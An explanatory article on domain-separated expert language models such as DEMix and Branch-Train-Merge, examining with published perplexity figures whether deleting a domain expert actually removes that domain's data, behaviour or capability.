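# Domain-separated expert language models, and whether removing an expert removes its knowledge

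## Experts, domains and three meanings of removal

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers usually train one on a single large pool of text, and all of it adjusts all of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. After training, there is no practical way to remove one source short of training again without it.

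Domain-separated models are an attempt to avoid this. Their developers sort the training text by source into domains, such as court opinions or medical papers, and train an expert for each domain. An expert is a whole model, or part of one, that learns mainly or only from its domain's text. If the developers have to remove the court opinions, they delete the law expert and keep the rest. Designs of this kind include DEMix layers (2021), Branch-Train-Merge (2022), SILO (2023), Branch-Train-MiX (2024), FlexOlmo (2025) and REX (2026). Whether deleting an expert removes its knowledge depends on the design and on what "removal" means.

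### Why developers want to withdraw a corpus

The most ordinary reason is contractual, because the right to use a dataset can expire and a licence may prohibit commercial use, as Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLEXOLMO*. Access can also depend on the user. For example, a company's coding assistant should draw on an internal repository only for engineers with permission to read it. Some text is also useful in one setting and unwelcome in another. Toxic posts help a model to classify toxicity, but a developer may not want them to influence a product for the general public.

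Privacy law is another motive for removal. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine-learning researchers often take it to cover trained models as well as datasets. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call that reading very much open to debate. They also explain that a model has no equivalent of a database row to delete, because training spreads the effect of each document over parameters that nobody can read directly.

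### Transformer blocks and mixtures of experts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table of embeddings. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block first applies attention, which moves information between positions. In "the court reversed the ruling because it was wrong", for example, attention can add information from "ruling" to the vector for "it". The block then applies a feedforward network to the vector at each position separately, typically using two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them.

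A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the one feedforward network in a block with several, which are its experts. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMIX Layers*, give the standard formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $\mathrm{FFN}_j$ is the $j$-th of $n$ experts, and $g_j(x)$ is the weight on that expert's output. The router computes these weights. In most MoE models, it multiplies $x$ by a matrix with one row per expert to get one score per expert, then keeps the few highest scores and converts them into weights. If the router selects experts 2 and 5 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the layer's output is $0.7\,\mathrm{FFN}_2(x) + 0.3\,\mathrm{FFN}_5(x)$, and the layer doesn't run the other experts on that token. The model can therefore store many networks while running only one or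 two per token.

Experts usually share one set of attention and embedding parameters. These process every token, whichever expert the router picks, so deleting an expert leaves them in place.

Developers can train the experts separately by copying a seed model, training each copy on its own, and joining the copies afterwards. This last step, called merging, can mean mixing the experts' outputs, averaging their weights, or placing a router over them. Some developers then add joint fine-tuning, which trains the merged model on text from all the domains together.

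The word "expert" is a bit misleading for ordinary MoE models, where the router learns for itself what to send to each expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats, on a newer model, an earlier analysis of the MoE model Mixtral, testing whether text from each source in the Pile, a large corpus assembled from named sources, goes disproportionately to particular experts. Mostly it does not, and routing stays close to what the make-up of the corpus alone would predict. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) does find that experts specialise, but much more narrowly than domain labels capture. For example, some respond mainly to front-end web code rather than to code in general. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that routing can favour certain experts for a domain while the neurons that matter for that domain remain scattered across many mixed experts. Wang,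 Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, report that in deeper layers even semantically unrelated inputs activate nearly the same experts.

So deleting an expert from an ordinary MoE model will not cleanly remove the model's knowledge of law or medicine. Experts correspond to domains only if the training procedure makes them do so.

Gururangan and colleagues concede that there is no settled definition of a domain, and they define it by provenance, meaning the dataset a document came from. Their eight training domains include 2.22 million US court opinions, a collection of medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon product reviews. This is a sensible unit for removal because licences attach to documents, not topics. But it doesn't sort documents by topic, so a newspaper article about a court ruling belongs to the news domain even if it quotes half the opinion.

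### Perplexity

The usual measure of how well a model handles a domain is perplexity on text from that domain which the developers kept out of training. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4. On average the model did as well as if it had been choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. If it then loses its law expert and the probabilities fall to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, perplexity rises to 8.

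Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only between models that split the same test text into the same tokens. Because perplexity is an average, a model can have high perplexity on legal prose and still recite one famous passage word for word.

### The data claim

"Removing an expert removes its knowledge" can be a claim about data, behaviour or capability. The data claim is that no remaining parameter was computed from the withdrawn corpus. The behaviour claim is that the model now performs like one built without the corpus. The capability claim is that the model can no longer do the domain's tasks and does not quickly regain them.

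To establish the data claim, one has to check which parameters the corpus updated during training, since no benchmark can establish it. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that their design fails this check because every domain updates the attention and embedding parameters, so disabling an expert does not guarantee that the model has fully forgotten the domain. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, make complete removal of a module's data one of their system's two requirements.

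The idea of arranging training so that deletion becomes easy is older than any of these designs. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. They worked with classifiers, which assign an input to a category, rather than with language models. The method runs as follows:

1. Split the training data into disjoint shards, so that each data point sits in exactly one.
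2. Train a separate constituent model on each shard, with no exchange of updates between them.
3. Within each shard, add the data slice by slice and save the parameters before each new slice.
4. To classify a new input, let the constituent models vote.

When someone withdraws a data point, the developer retrains only the constituent model that used it, since the others never depended on it. Retraining starts from the last state saved before the model was trained on the slice containing the point, and leaves the point out. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many different models. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore require that training on a point and then unlearning it give exactly the same distribution of models as never training on it.

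How much time this saves depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points because models trained on small shards are weaker.

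Bourtoule and colleagues narrowed that gap by starting every constituent model from a base model trained on public data. In a test with ten shards, top-5 accuracy then fell by less than one point. The domain-separated designs that start from a seed model make much the same trade-off. In both cases, deleting a shard or an expert does not remove what the base model learned from its own training text.

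A second choice in SISA matters even more for MoE models. Bourtoule and colleagues considered replacing the vote with a controller, a small model that learns which constituent model to rely on for each input. The gain in accuracy was modest, and the controller would need retraining whenever someone withdrew data used to train it. A router is this kind of controller, so if the withdrawn corpus helped train it, the data claim fails for the router even if none of the remaining experts were trained on that corpus.

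SISA's shards are random samples by default, so each constituent model learns a bit of everything and removing one doesn't remove any particular skill. In the later designs, removing a domain expert is meant to remove a skill. Bourtoule and colleagues came close to this when they suggested that a developer who can predict which users will ask for deletion could group those users' data into separate, small shards.

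### The behaviour claim and the removal share

The natural comparison for testing the behaviour claim is the trained-without baseline, which is the same system built without the corpus in question. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should require a model to be at least approximately indistinguishable from this baseline. Many evaluations skip the comparison and count wrong answers about the deleted material. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on such a test, even though a model that never had the data would still get some answers partly right.

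Gururangan and colleagues ran the comparison for their own design. They measured perplexity on a domain with all experts active, then with that domain's expert switched off, and then for a system that they had retrained from scratch without the domain. Those three measurements give the removal share:

$$\text{removal share} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{deleted}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{full}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{without}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{full}}}$$

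Suppose perplexity on legal text is 10 for the full model, 18 after the law expert is deleted, and 20 for the baseline trained without the legal corpus. The share is then (18 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 0.8, which means that deletion raises perplexity by 80% as much as leaving the corpus out of training does. A share of 0 means that deletion changed nothing, and a share of 1 means that it matched the baseline. A share above 1 means that the model does worse than the baseline, which is an overshoot rather than a more thorough removal.

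The ratio is simple arithmetic on perplexities, not an established metric. If the other domains already cover most of what the corpus contains, the two numbers in the denominator are close together, and small errors change the result a lot. The baseline is also never an exact match for the system it is compared with. Gururangan and colleagues replaced the missing domain with out-of-copyright books, so their retrained system had one more working expert than the system with an expert switched off.

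For large models, full retraining may cost too much. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes if the developer discloses them, such as a retraining study at smaller scale or the strongest checkpoint from before the data was added. In designs that copy their experts from a seed model, the seed model is an obvious substitute if its training text did not include the corpus.

Even a share near 1 does not establish the data claim, because the corpus may have influenced the shared parameters during training in ways that average perplexity is too coarse to detect.

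### The capability claim

Someone worried about dangerous content wants the model to be unable to help, and to stay that way, which is more than clean provenance or a matching perplexity. The data claim does not guarantee this. Suppose a law expert and a news expert share no parameters. The law corpus contains an opinion holding that landlords must return deposits within thirty days, and the news corpus contains an article about the ruling. If the law expert is deleted, no remaining parameter was influenced by the law corpus, but the model can still say how long a landlord has because it learned the rule from the article.

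Whether that counts as failure depends on who asked for the deletion. The owner of the law corpus has no complaint, since the article was never theirs. Yoon and colleagues also hold that a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer if the information also appears in data the developer may use. But if the rule had been a recipe for a toxin, the deletion would have achieved very little.

The surviving copy can also be less obvious than a news article. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could produce exactly when given the first. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word. Near-duplicates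 and shorter overlapping fragments had stayed in the data, and some sequences, such as counting, were predictable. With stricter filters that also caught partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The effect of removing text therefore depends heavily on how broadly one defines what to remove, and a definition based on source doesn't cover copies elsewhere.

The behaviour claim also falls short, but for a different reason. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models agreed almost perfectly. By the behaviour claim, this removed the bilingual model's Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much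 faster than the oracle did. This is called relearning, which means regaining removed knowledge through later training faster than a model that never had it would learn it. An experiment with arithmetic, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, had the same result.

The test needs the oracle's speed as a baseline. Any model will learn Korean if trained on enough of it, so only recovery faster than the oracle's suggests that something was left behind. Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, with randomly initialised weights, to imitate the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both imitators had the same outputs to copy but differed in their starting weights. In a model that has lost an expert, shared parameters that were updated on the deleted corpus could give later training the same kind of head start.

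## DEMix layers (2021): separate feedforward experts, shared attention

A DEMix layer (short for "domain expert mixture") replaces the feedforward network in a transformer block with a separate one for each domain. All domains share the rest of the transformer. Deleting a domain's networks therefore leaves attention and embedding parameters that were also trained on that domain's data. The effect of the deletion depends on how much of what the model learned from that data is stored in the deleted networks and how much is in the shared parameters.

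Gururangan and colleagues used eight training domains. Court opinions, medical papers, computer science papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews each have a recognisable style. The other three, which overlap a good deal, are 1B (30 million newswire sentences), RealNews (35 million news articles) and WebText (8 million web documents on any subject). WebText and RealNews are the difficult cases in nearly every experiment.

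### Which parameters each domain trains

Training works as follows:

1. Build a transformer with random initial weights in which every block has eight feedforward networks instead of one, each of the usual size. The law expert is the set of all the law networks, one from each block.
2. Label every training document with the dataset it came from.
3. Pass every token of a court opinion through the law network in each block. The attention and embedding parameters process the tokens of all documents.
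4. Adjust the law expert using the errors on court opinions alone, and adjust the shared parameters using the errors on all eight domains together.

In the notation for mixtures of experts, a document with the domain label $d$ gives expert $j$ the weight

$$g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weights come straight from the label, so there is no router to train.

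Gururangan and colleagues divided their graphics processors (GPUs) evenly among the eight domains. The smallest model used 32 GPUs, four per domain. The four law GPUs synchronised the law expert among themselves, while all 32 synchronised the shared parameters. Every domain got the same amount of training, although the Reddit corpus has 25 billion words and the newswire corpus only 700 million. The law domain's court opinions therefore supplied about an eighth of the text that trained the shared attention and embedding parameters.

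The published model sizes give a rough estimate of how many parameters are shared. The smallest model has 512 million parameters in total and 125 million per GPU, which holds the shared parameters plus one expert. The other seven experts therefore have 387 million parameters, or about 55 million each, which leaves about 70 million shared. So more than half of the parameters that process each token in this model are shared. In the largest model, with 7.0 billion parameters in total and 1.3 billion per GPU, the same calculation gives a shared fraction of a little under 40%.

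Deleting the law expert from the smallest model removes about 11% of its parameters. Court opinions also directly adjusted the 70 million shared parameters, and deleting the expert does not undo those changes. Strictly speaking, court opinions influenced the other experts too. The news expert never processed one, but training calculated its updates from vectors that had passed through the shared attention, which court opinions had already altered. This influence may be tiny, but no parameter in the finished model has the value it would have had without the legal corpus.

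Many MoE models alternate expert layers with ordinary feedforward layers shared by all tokens. Gururangan and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and performance on the training domains fell, with the largest losses in domains whose vocabulary overlaps least with the others. They suspect that a shared layer forces very different domains through the same bottleneck. They did not try separating the attention parameters too. Branch-Train-Merge did so the following year by training a whole model per domain.

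### Weighting experts by a Bayesian estimate of the domain

Text that a user types in has no domain label, and it may belong to several domains or to none of the eight. At this stage, DEMix treats the domain as an unknown and averages the experts' predictions:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, D_t = j)\; p(D_t = j \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $D_t$ is the domain of the text at position $t$. The first factor is the probability of the next token when expert $j$ processes the text, and the second is the probability that the text belongs to domain $j$, judging by what has come so far. Bayes' rule supplies that second factor:

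$$p(D_t = j \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_{<t} \mid D_t = j)\; p(D_t = j)}{\sum_{j'=1}^{n} p(x_{<t} \mid D_t = j')\; p(D_t = j')}$$

The term $p(x_{<t} \mid D_t = j)$ measures how well expert $j$ predicts the text so far. Language models already compute this kind of probability, so the calculation needs no extra component.

Suppose a model has only a law expert and a news expert, and both domains are equally likely beforehand. If the law expert gives the text so far a probability of 8 in a billion and the news expert gives it 2 in a billion, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the law expert gives the next token, "appellant", a probability of 0.10 and the news expert gives it 0.02, the model gives it 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.084. The ratios between the experts' probabilities multiply over a long text, so one or two experts usually end up with nearly all the weight.

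The remaining ingredient is the prior, $p(D_t = j)$, which is the probability of each domain before the current text counts as evidence. Gururangan and colleagues tried three versions:

- **Uniform:** every domain is equally likely.
- **Updating:** the prior is a moving average of the weights from earlier text, in which each step further back counts 0.3 times as much.
- **Cached:** the model first processes 100 sequences (102,400 tokens) of similar text, and the weights that result serve as a fixed prior.

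The choice makes a large difference on text from domains the models had not trained on. Gururangan and colleagues collected eight such domains, including tweets, computer code and restaurant reviews. For the smallest model, average perplexity on these was 28.8 with the best single expert for each domain, 24.5 with the uniform prior, 21.9 with the updating prior and 21.4 with the cached prior. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters per GPU scored 25.9.

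This way of weighting experts also helps with deletion. In SISA, a trained controller would need retraining after a withdrawal, but the DEMix rule has no trained parameters of its own that could retain traces of the withdrawn corpus. When a developer deletes an expert, its term drops out of both sums and the other weights scale up to add to one. In the example above, the news expert would get all the weight, and the probability of "appellant" would fall from 0.084 to 0.02.

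After an expert is deleted, text from its domain automatically goes to whichever remaining experts predict it best, and the weights give some idea of how good those substitutes are. Reddit text gets about 80% of its weight from the Reddit expert, 11% from WebText and 8% from RealNews. COVID-19 papers draw on the medical, RealNews and newswire experts. Commercial contracts go mainly to the WebText expert rather than the one trained on court opinions, so deleting the law expert to remove legal ability in general would probably change very little about how the model handles a contract.

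### Evidence that the experts specialise

To test whether the experts differ, Gururangan and colleagues ran each expert of the largest model on all eight domains and divided its perplexity on each domain by that of the expert trained on that domain. The resulting eight-by-eight matrix has ones on the diagonal, and a value above one means that an expert does worse on a domain than the expert trained on it.

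On every domain, the expert trained on that domain did best. The other experts' results varied widely, and Gururangan and colleagues plot the ratios on a scale that runs up to eight. The newswire and medical experts did poorly on most other domains. The WebText and RealNews experts did much better on other domains, presumably because web pages and news articles contain some medical, legal and product text. Experts that do well across domains are good substitutes when a developer deletes another expert.

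Experts also tend to do better on domains that are similar to their own. Gururangan and colleagues measured similarity by how many bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) two domains share, and found a moderate correlation with expert performance (r = 0.40, p = 0.001), meaning that overlap accounts for about 16% of the variation. Even this may be too high, because the calculation seems to include the eight pairs that match a domain with itself. Those pairs have complete overlap and the best possible score, so they would raise the correlation. The reported t-statistic of 3.45 is almost exactly what a correlation of 0.40 gives for 64 pairs, the total when these eight are included.

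The specialisation appears to come from the domain labels. For comparison, Gururangan and colleagues trained models with GShard, an earlier MoE design in which a learned router picks two experts for every token. On the same eight domains, the router spread each domain's tokens over many experts, so that model has no court-opinions expert to delete. At the smallest size, GShard had about twice as many parameters in total as DEMix. It was slightly better on the training domains (17.2 against 17.8) but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones (24.0 against 21.4).

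Separating the domains hurts performance on the broad ones, though. In the largest models, DEMix with the correct domain label and an ordinary transformer both averaged 13.8 on the training domains. DEMix was better on reviews (12.6 against 14.0) and computer science papers (12.2 against 13.5), but worse on WebText (14.6 against 13.8), RealNews (13.3 against 12.5) and Reddit (30.6 against 28.4), which gain more from sharing parameters with other text. Mixing the experts lowered the DEMix average to 13.4 and closed the gap on Reddit, but not on WebText or RealNews.

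### The removal test

Gururangan and colleagues ran the three-way comparison used to calculate the removal share on their smallest model, one domain at a time. The table lists the perplexities they reported, and the last column gives the removal share calculated from them.

| Domain | Expert on | Expert off | Retrained without the domain | Removal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B (newswire) | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71% |
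| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| WebText | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| RealNews | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
| Reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82% |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

All three systems used the cached prior, so even with the law expert off, the model used 100 sequences of legal text to estimate which of the other experts predict it best. This is the right way to test removal because it gives any leftover ability on legal text a good chance of showing up in the results.

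On average, switching off the expert raises perplexity by 10.3 points and leaving the domain out of training raises it by 12.4, so the removal share is about 83%. This slightly overstates how well the design works, because two domains have shares above 100%, which offset the lower shares elsewhere. Across the other six domains, the share is 77%.

Removing the law expert more than doubles perplexity on court opinions, leaving it only 1.8 points below that of a model trained without them. Removing the medical expert raises perplexity on medical papers by 6.2 points, which is 65% of the 9.5-point increase from retraining without those papers and the lowest share of any domain. Without its medical expert, the model still predicts medical papers noticeably better than a model that never trained on them.

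The shared parameters are the more natural explanation for the difference. Overlap with other domains does not account for it, since the retrained model had the same seven other domains to learn from. Fragments of drug names and anatomical terms are common in medical papers and rare elsewhere, so their embeddings probably got much of their training from the medical corpus, and removing the expert leaves those embeddings in place. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

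The exact percentages also need caution, because each model was trained only once and it is unknown how much a gap of two or three points would change in a second run. The percentages also depend on the scale. Medicine's share is 65% when measured in perplexity, but 71% when measured in the logarithm of perplexity, which is what training minimises.

### Shares above 100%

Perplexity on WebText is 27.3 with the WebText expert switched off, but 25.4 in the model retrained without WebText. RealNews shows the same pattern. Switching off an expert cannot remove more of a corpus than the model learned from it, so the extra perplexity must come from another difference between the two models or from chance.

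The obvious candidate is the set of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg that replaced the missing domain and gave the retrained model an eighth expert. Gururangan and colleagues needed eight because their cluster allocated GPUs in groups of eight. In a separate experiment, they used the Bayesian weights to find which of the original experts was closest to Gutenberg text, and it was the WebText expert. So a Gutenberg expert probably helps quite a lot with miscellaneous web prose and hardly at all with medical papers.

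How the model's parts fit together may also matter. In the full model, the shared attention was trained alongside a WebText expert, and some of what it learned may be useful only with that expert. After the expert is removed, the remaining experts have to work with attention that is partly fitted to it, a problem the retrained model doesn't have. The differences of 1.9 points for WebText and 1.7 for RealNews could also be partly luck, because they come from single runs.

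The shared parameters may have kept something of WebText even though the share is above 100%. Suppose they kept enough to lower perplexity by 1 point, while the Gutenberg expert lowered the retrained model's perplexity by 3. The model with the deleted expert would then be 2 points worse than the retrained model, which is about what happened.

The same problem affects the other rows to a lesser degree. Any help from the Gutenberg expert lowers the retrained model's perplexity, which shrinks the denominator and raises the removal share, so even the 65% for medicine may be too high. Switching off the Gutenberg expert in the retrained model as well would have been an easy control, since it needs no further training and leaves both models with seven experts.

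Gururangan and colleagues conjecture from the results that most domain-specific learning happens inside the experts, which seems a fair reading for court opinions in particular. Their 2022 conference version repeats the warning that removing an expert can't guarantee forgetting, because the model still has shared parameters. It adds that a model may still produce harmful text after losing the expert trained on such material, and leaves the question of how likely that is to further research. The wording also became more careful. A figure caption in the first version describes removal as a way to "forget" unwanted domains, while the 2022 caption describes it as a way to reduce their influence.

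*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which introduces REX, reaches a similar conclusion for a different design. It reports that attention and shared feedforward networks hold part of a model's hazardous knowledge, and that removing experts cannot remove that part.

### Scale, measurement and small domains

Gururangan and colleagues trained DEMix at four sizes but tested removal only at the smallest. Shared parameters make up a smaller fraction of the larger models, so deleting an expert might remove more knowledge there. But the larger models also have more shared parameters in total, about seven times as many in the largest, and these could hold more traces of the deleted expert's domain. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

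The test also measured only perplexity. An average over ten million words of test text gives a decent picture of how well a model predicts medical prose in general, but it doesn't show whether the model can still answer a medical question or how quickly it would relearn the domain. The test supports a version of the behaviour claim, at one scale, and provides very little evidence about the capability claim.

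Gururangan and colleagues also treated all domains equally, another favourable condition, and assumed that each had enough text to train its expert properly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested DEMix where this assumption fails, as a comparison for their own modular design. They divided two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics into one large domain of 44 topics and four small domains of one topic each, such as "Alien Encounters".

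Each model's score is its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the fully trained ordinary one, and 0.25 means the ordinary model was already that good a quarter of the way through training. DEMix scored 0.25 on the large domain. On the small domains, it scored 0.18 on topics it was meant to keep and 0.26 on topics it was meant to lose, so it was no better at the ones it was meant to keep. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on what they were meant to keep and 0.78 on what they were meant to lack.

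Roland and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a large feedforward network shared by all domains. Without one, each expert has to learn basic language from its own domain, and a small domain doesn't contain enough text for that. After fine-tuning on the removed topics, DEMix rose only to 0.30. This isn't good evidence that it resists relearning, because it had learned so little in the first place that it had little to recover.

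This test comes from the designers of a competing method and used models of around 26 million parameters, apparently without the Bayesian mixing, so it is weak evidence about how well DEMix can perform. It still matters for withdrawal, because the corpus someone wants to withdraw will often be small.

### Experts added after the main training

A corpus added after the initial training is much easier to remove, because only one expert learns from it. Gururangan and colleagues use the Bayesian weights to find the existing expert nearest to the new domain, copy it, and train the copy on the new text while the shared parameters and all other experts stay frozen. They did this for eight new domains, training for up to an hour on eight GPUs for each. Average perplexity on those domains fell from 21.4 to 16.0 in the smallest model and from 17.0 to 12.5 in the largest. When they instead continued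 training all the parameters of an ordinary transformer on a new domain, its perplexity on the original eight domains rose by an average of 70% at the smallest size.

Deleting an expert added in this way restores exactly the model that existed before, so the data claim holds for its corpus. But the new expert also depends on the data used to train the expert it was copied from. The expert for COVID-19 papers began as a copy of the medical expert, so its weights derive partly from the medical papers. If the owner of the medical papers withdrew them, the developer would have to delete the medical expert and either delete the COVID-19 expert too or retrain it from a different starting point.

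## Branch-Train-Merge (2022): a separate model for each domain

DEMix trains its attention and embedding parameters on every domain, and these remain when a developer deletes an expert. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) shares no parameters between experts. It trains a complete language model for each domain, so deleting the law expert means deleting a whole model. The remaining experts still all descend from one seed model. In the largest version of the system, most experts began as blends of older experts instead of direct copies of the seed.

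### Seed, branch, train, merge

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to make training cheaper. Ordinary training of a large model has to synchronise many GPUs at every update, whereas experts with no shared parameters can train at different times on different machines. At the largest size, the separate experts completed 33% more updates per second than an ordinary transformer. The procedure has four steps:

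1. Train a seed model on some corpus, using part of the total computing budget.
2. Branch: make one copy of the seed model for each domain.
3. Train each copy on its own domain, with no exchange of updates between copies.
4. Merge: add the finished experts to the collection.

Despite its name, the final "merge" step keeps the experts as separate models, with their weights unchanged, until someone uses them.

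Li and colleagues used the same eight training domains as DEMix and the same eight unfamiliar ones for testing. Their experts had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and in the main experiments the seed phase took half of the updates. At the smallest size, 16 GPUs trained the seed model for 40,000 updates, then two GPUs trained each expert for another 40,000. If the seed phase drew equally on all eight domains, court opinions would have used the equivalent of two GPUs in both phases, so half of the training on them would have happened before the law expert existed.

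At the smallest size, the finished system predicted text better than both DEMix and an ordinary transformer with the same training budget. Its average perplexity on the training domains was 17.2, against 18.2 for DEMix and 19.9 for the transformer. Li and colleagues credit the complete separation of the experts, although their system also had about twice as many total parameters as DEMix. Across eight random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.02 for their system and 0.82 for DEMix, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences in the DEMix removal test.

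### Mixing outputs or averaging weights

A developer can use the experts in two ways. One is to run them all on the same text and mix their output probabilities, using the same Bayesian weighting as DEMix, so deleting an expert also works the same way. The drawback is that running many models at once takes more computation.

The other is to average the experts' parameters into a single model of ordinary size:

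$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is all the parameters of expert $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. Equal weights work badly. With experts of 1.3 billion parameters, the equal average had a perplexity of 18.0 on the training domains, worse than the ordinary transformer's 14.2. Weights based on how well each expert fits the target domain lowered it to 13.4, close to the 13.0 from mixing the experts' outputs. But the developer then needs a different average for each kind of text.

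Averaging also depends on the seed phase. When Li and colleagues skipped it and started all the experts from identical random weights, the averaged model's perplexity was in the thousands. Their explanation, which fits earlier research, is that averaging works only for models that have shared part of their training. If models train separately from the start, the same parameter may serve different purposes in each, and the average of its values won't work in any of them.

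Mixing outputs doesn't require a seed phase. Without one, no expert's parameters depend on another expert's corpus, so the data claim about deletion holds for every domain. At the largest size, skipping the seed phase raised perplexity from 13.0 to 13.3 on the training domains and from 16.3 to 17.8 on the unfamiliar ones.

### Domain experts against random splits

Eight models might do better than one just because they have more parameters in total. To test this, Li and colleagues pooled the text from all eight domains, divided it at random into eight portions, and ran the same procedure on those, including the seed phase. At 125 million parameters per expert, average perplexity over all 16 domains was 24.7 for the random collection, 19.8 for the domain experts and 22.5 for a single ordinary transformer, so the random collection did worse than one model an eighth of its size. At 1.3 billion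 parameters per expert, the figures were 18.9, 14.6 and 16.3, respectively.

Li and colleagues suspect that models trained on random portions all make similar errors, which mixing can't cancel out. How the training budget is divided probably matters too. After branching, each model processes only an eighth as much text per update as the ordinary transformer does. A domain expert trains on one kind of text, while a model trained on a random portion has to learn eight kinds from the same amount of text and ends up undertrained on all of them.

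Specialisation makes the design work and gives deletion an effect. Deleting one model from the random collection would remove no particular skill, as with SISA's random shards. But the comparison doesn't show that a domain's knowledge exists only in its expert. The law expert can be the best model of court opinions while the other seven retain a good deal of knowledge about them from the seed phase.

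### The removal test across five seed corpora

Li and colleagues tested removal at the smallest model size. For each of the eight domains, they switched off the domain's expert and measured how much perplexity rose on that domain's text. They did this for five systems that differed only in the text used to train the seed model: the eight domains themselves, Wikipedia, C4 (a cleaned crawl of the web), StackOverflow (questions and answers about programming) and JavaScript code. The first two columns of figures are their averages over the eight domains, and the last two are calculated from those averages.

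| Seed corpus | Perplexity, all experts on | Rise with the domain's expert off | Resulting perplexity | Rise in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight training domains | 17.2 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 55% |
| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 11.9 | 29.6 | 67% |
| C4 | 17.9 | 11.8 | 29.7 | 66% |
| StackOverflow | 18.4 | 12.7 | 31.1 | 69% |
| JavaScript | 19.2 | 13.6 | 32.8 | 71% |

Deletion has a large effect in every row. The effect is smallest where the seed model had already trained on the domain, as one would expect if the other experts had kept some of that training. Perplexity after deletion is 32.8 with the JavaScript seed and 26.6 with the eight-domain seed.

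Some of the 6.2 points reflect the quality of the seed model rather than retained knowledge. A model trained on JavaScript has learned little about English prose, so it gives every expert a poor start, and the two systems are already 2.0 points apart with all experts on. The other 4.2 points may also come partly from the quality of the seed. The law expert can make up for a poor start during 40,000 updates on court opinions, but the news expert never trains on court opinions after branching. When the news expert is used in place of the law expert, it therefore depends more on the general English learned by the seed model.

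The Wikipedia row gives a better comparison. With all experts on, the system with the Wikipedia seed is only half a point worse than the one with the eight-domain seed, but after deletion it is 3.0 points worse. The four seeds trained on other corpora differ a lot in quality, yet their percentage rises all fall between 66% and 71%, well above the eight-domain seed's 55%. This suggests that traces of the deleted domain account for a good part of the difference.

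It still isn't proof, because an eight-domain seed also teaches each expert about the seven domains that weren't removed. A news expert that has trained on Reddit comments and medical papers may be a better substitute for the law expert even if it has never processed a court opinion. The trained-without baseline would settle this, but it requires, for each domain, a seed model trained on the other seven and seven experts branched from that seed. Li and colleagues didn't build it, so there is no removal share to calculate. Eight more runs at this size seem feasible, given that they had already repeated their main experiment eight times.

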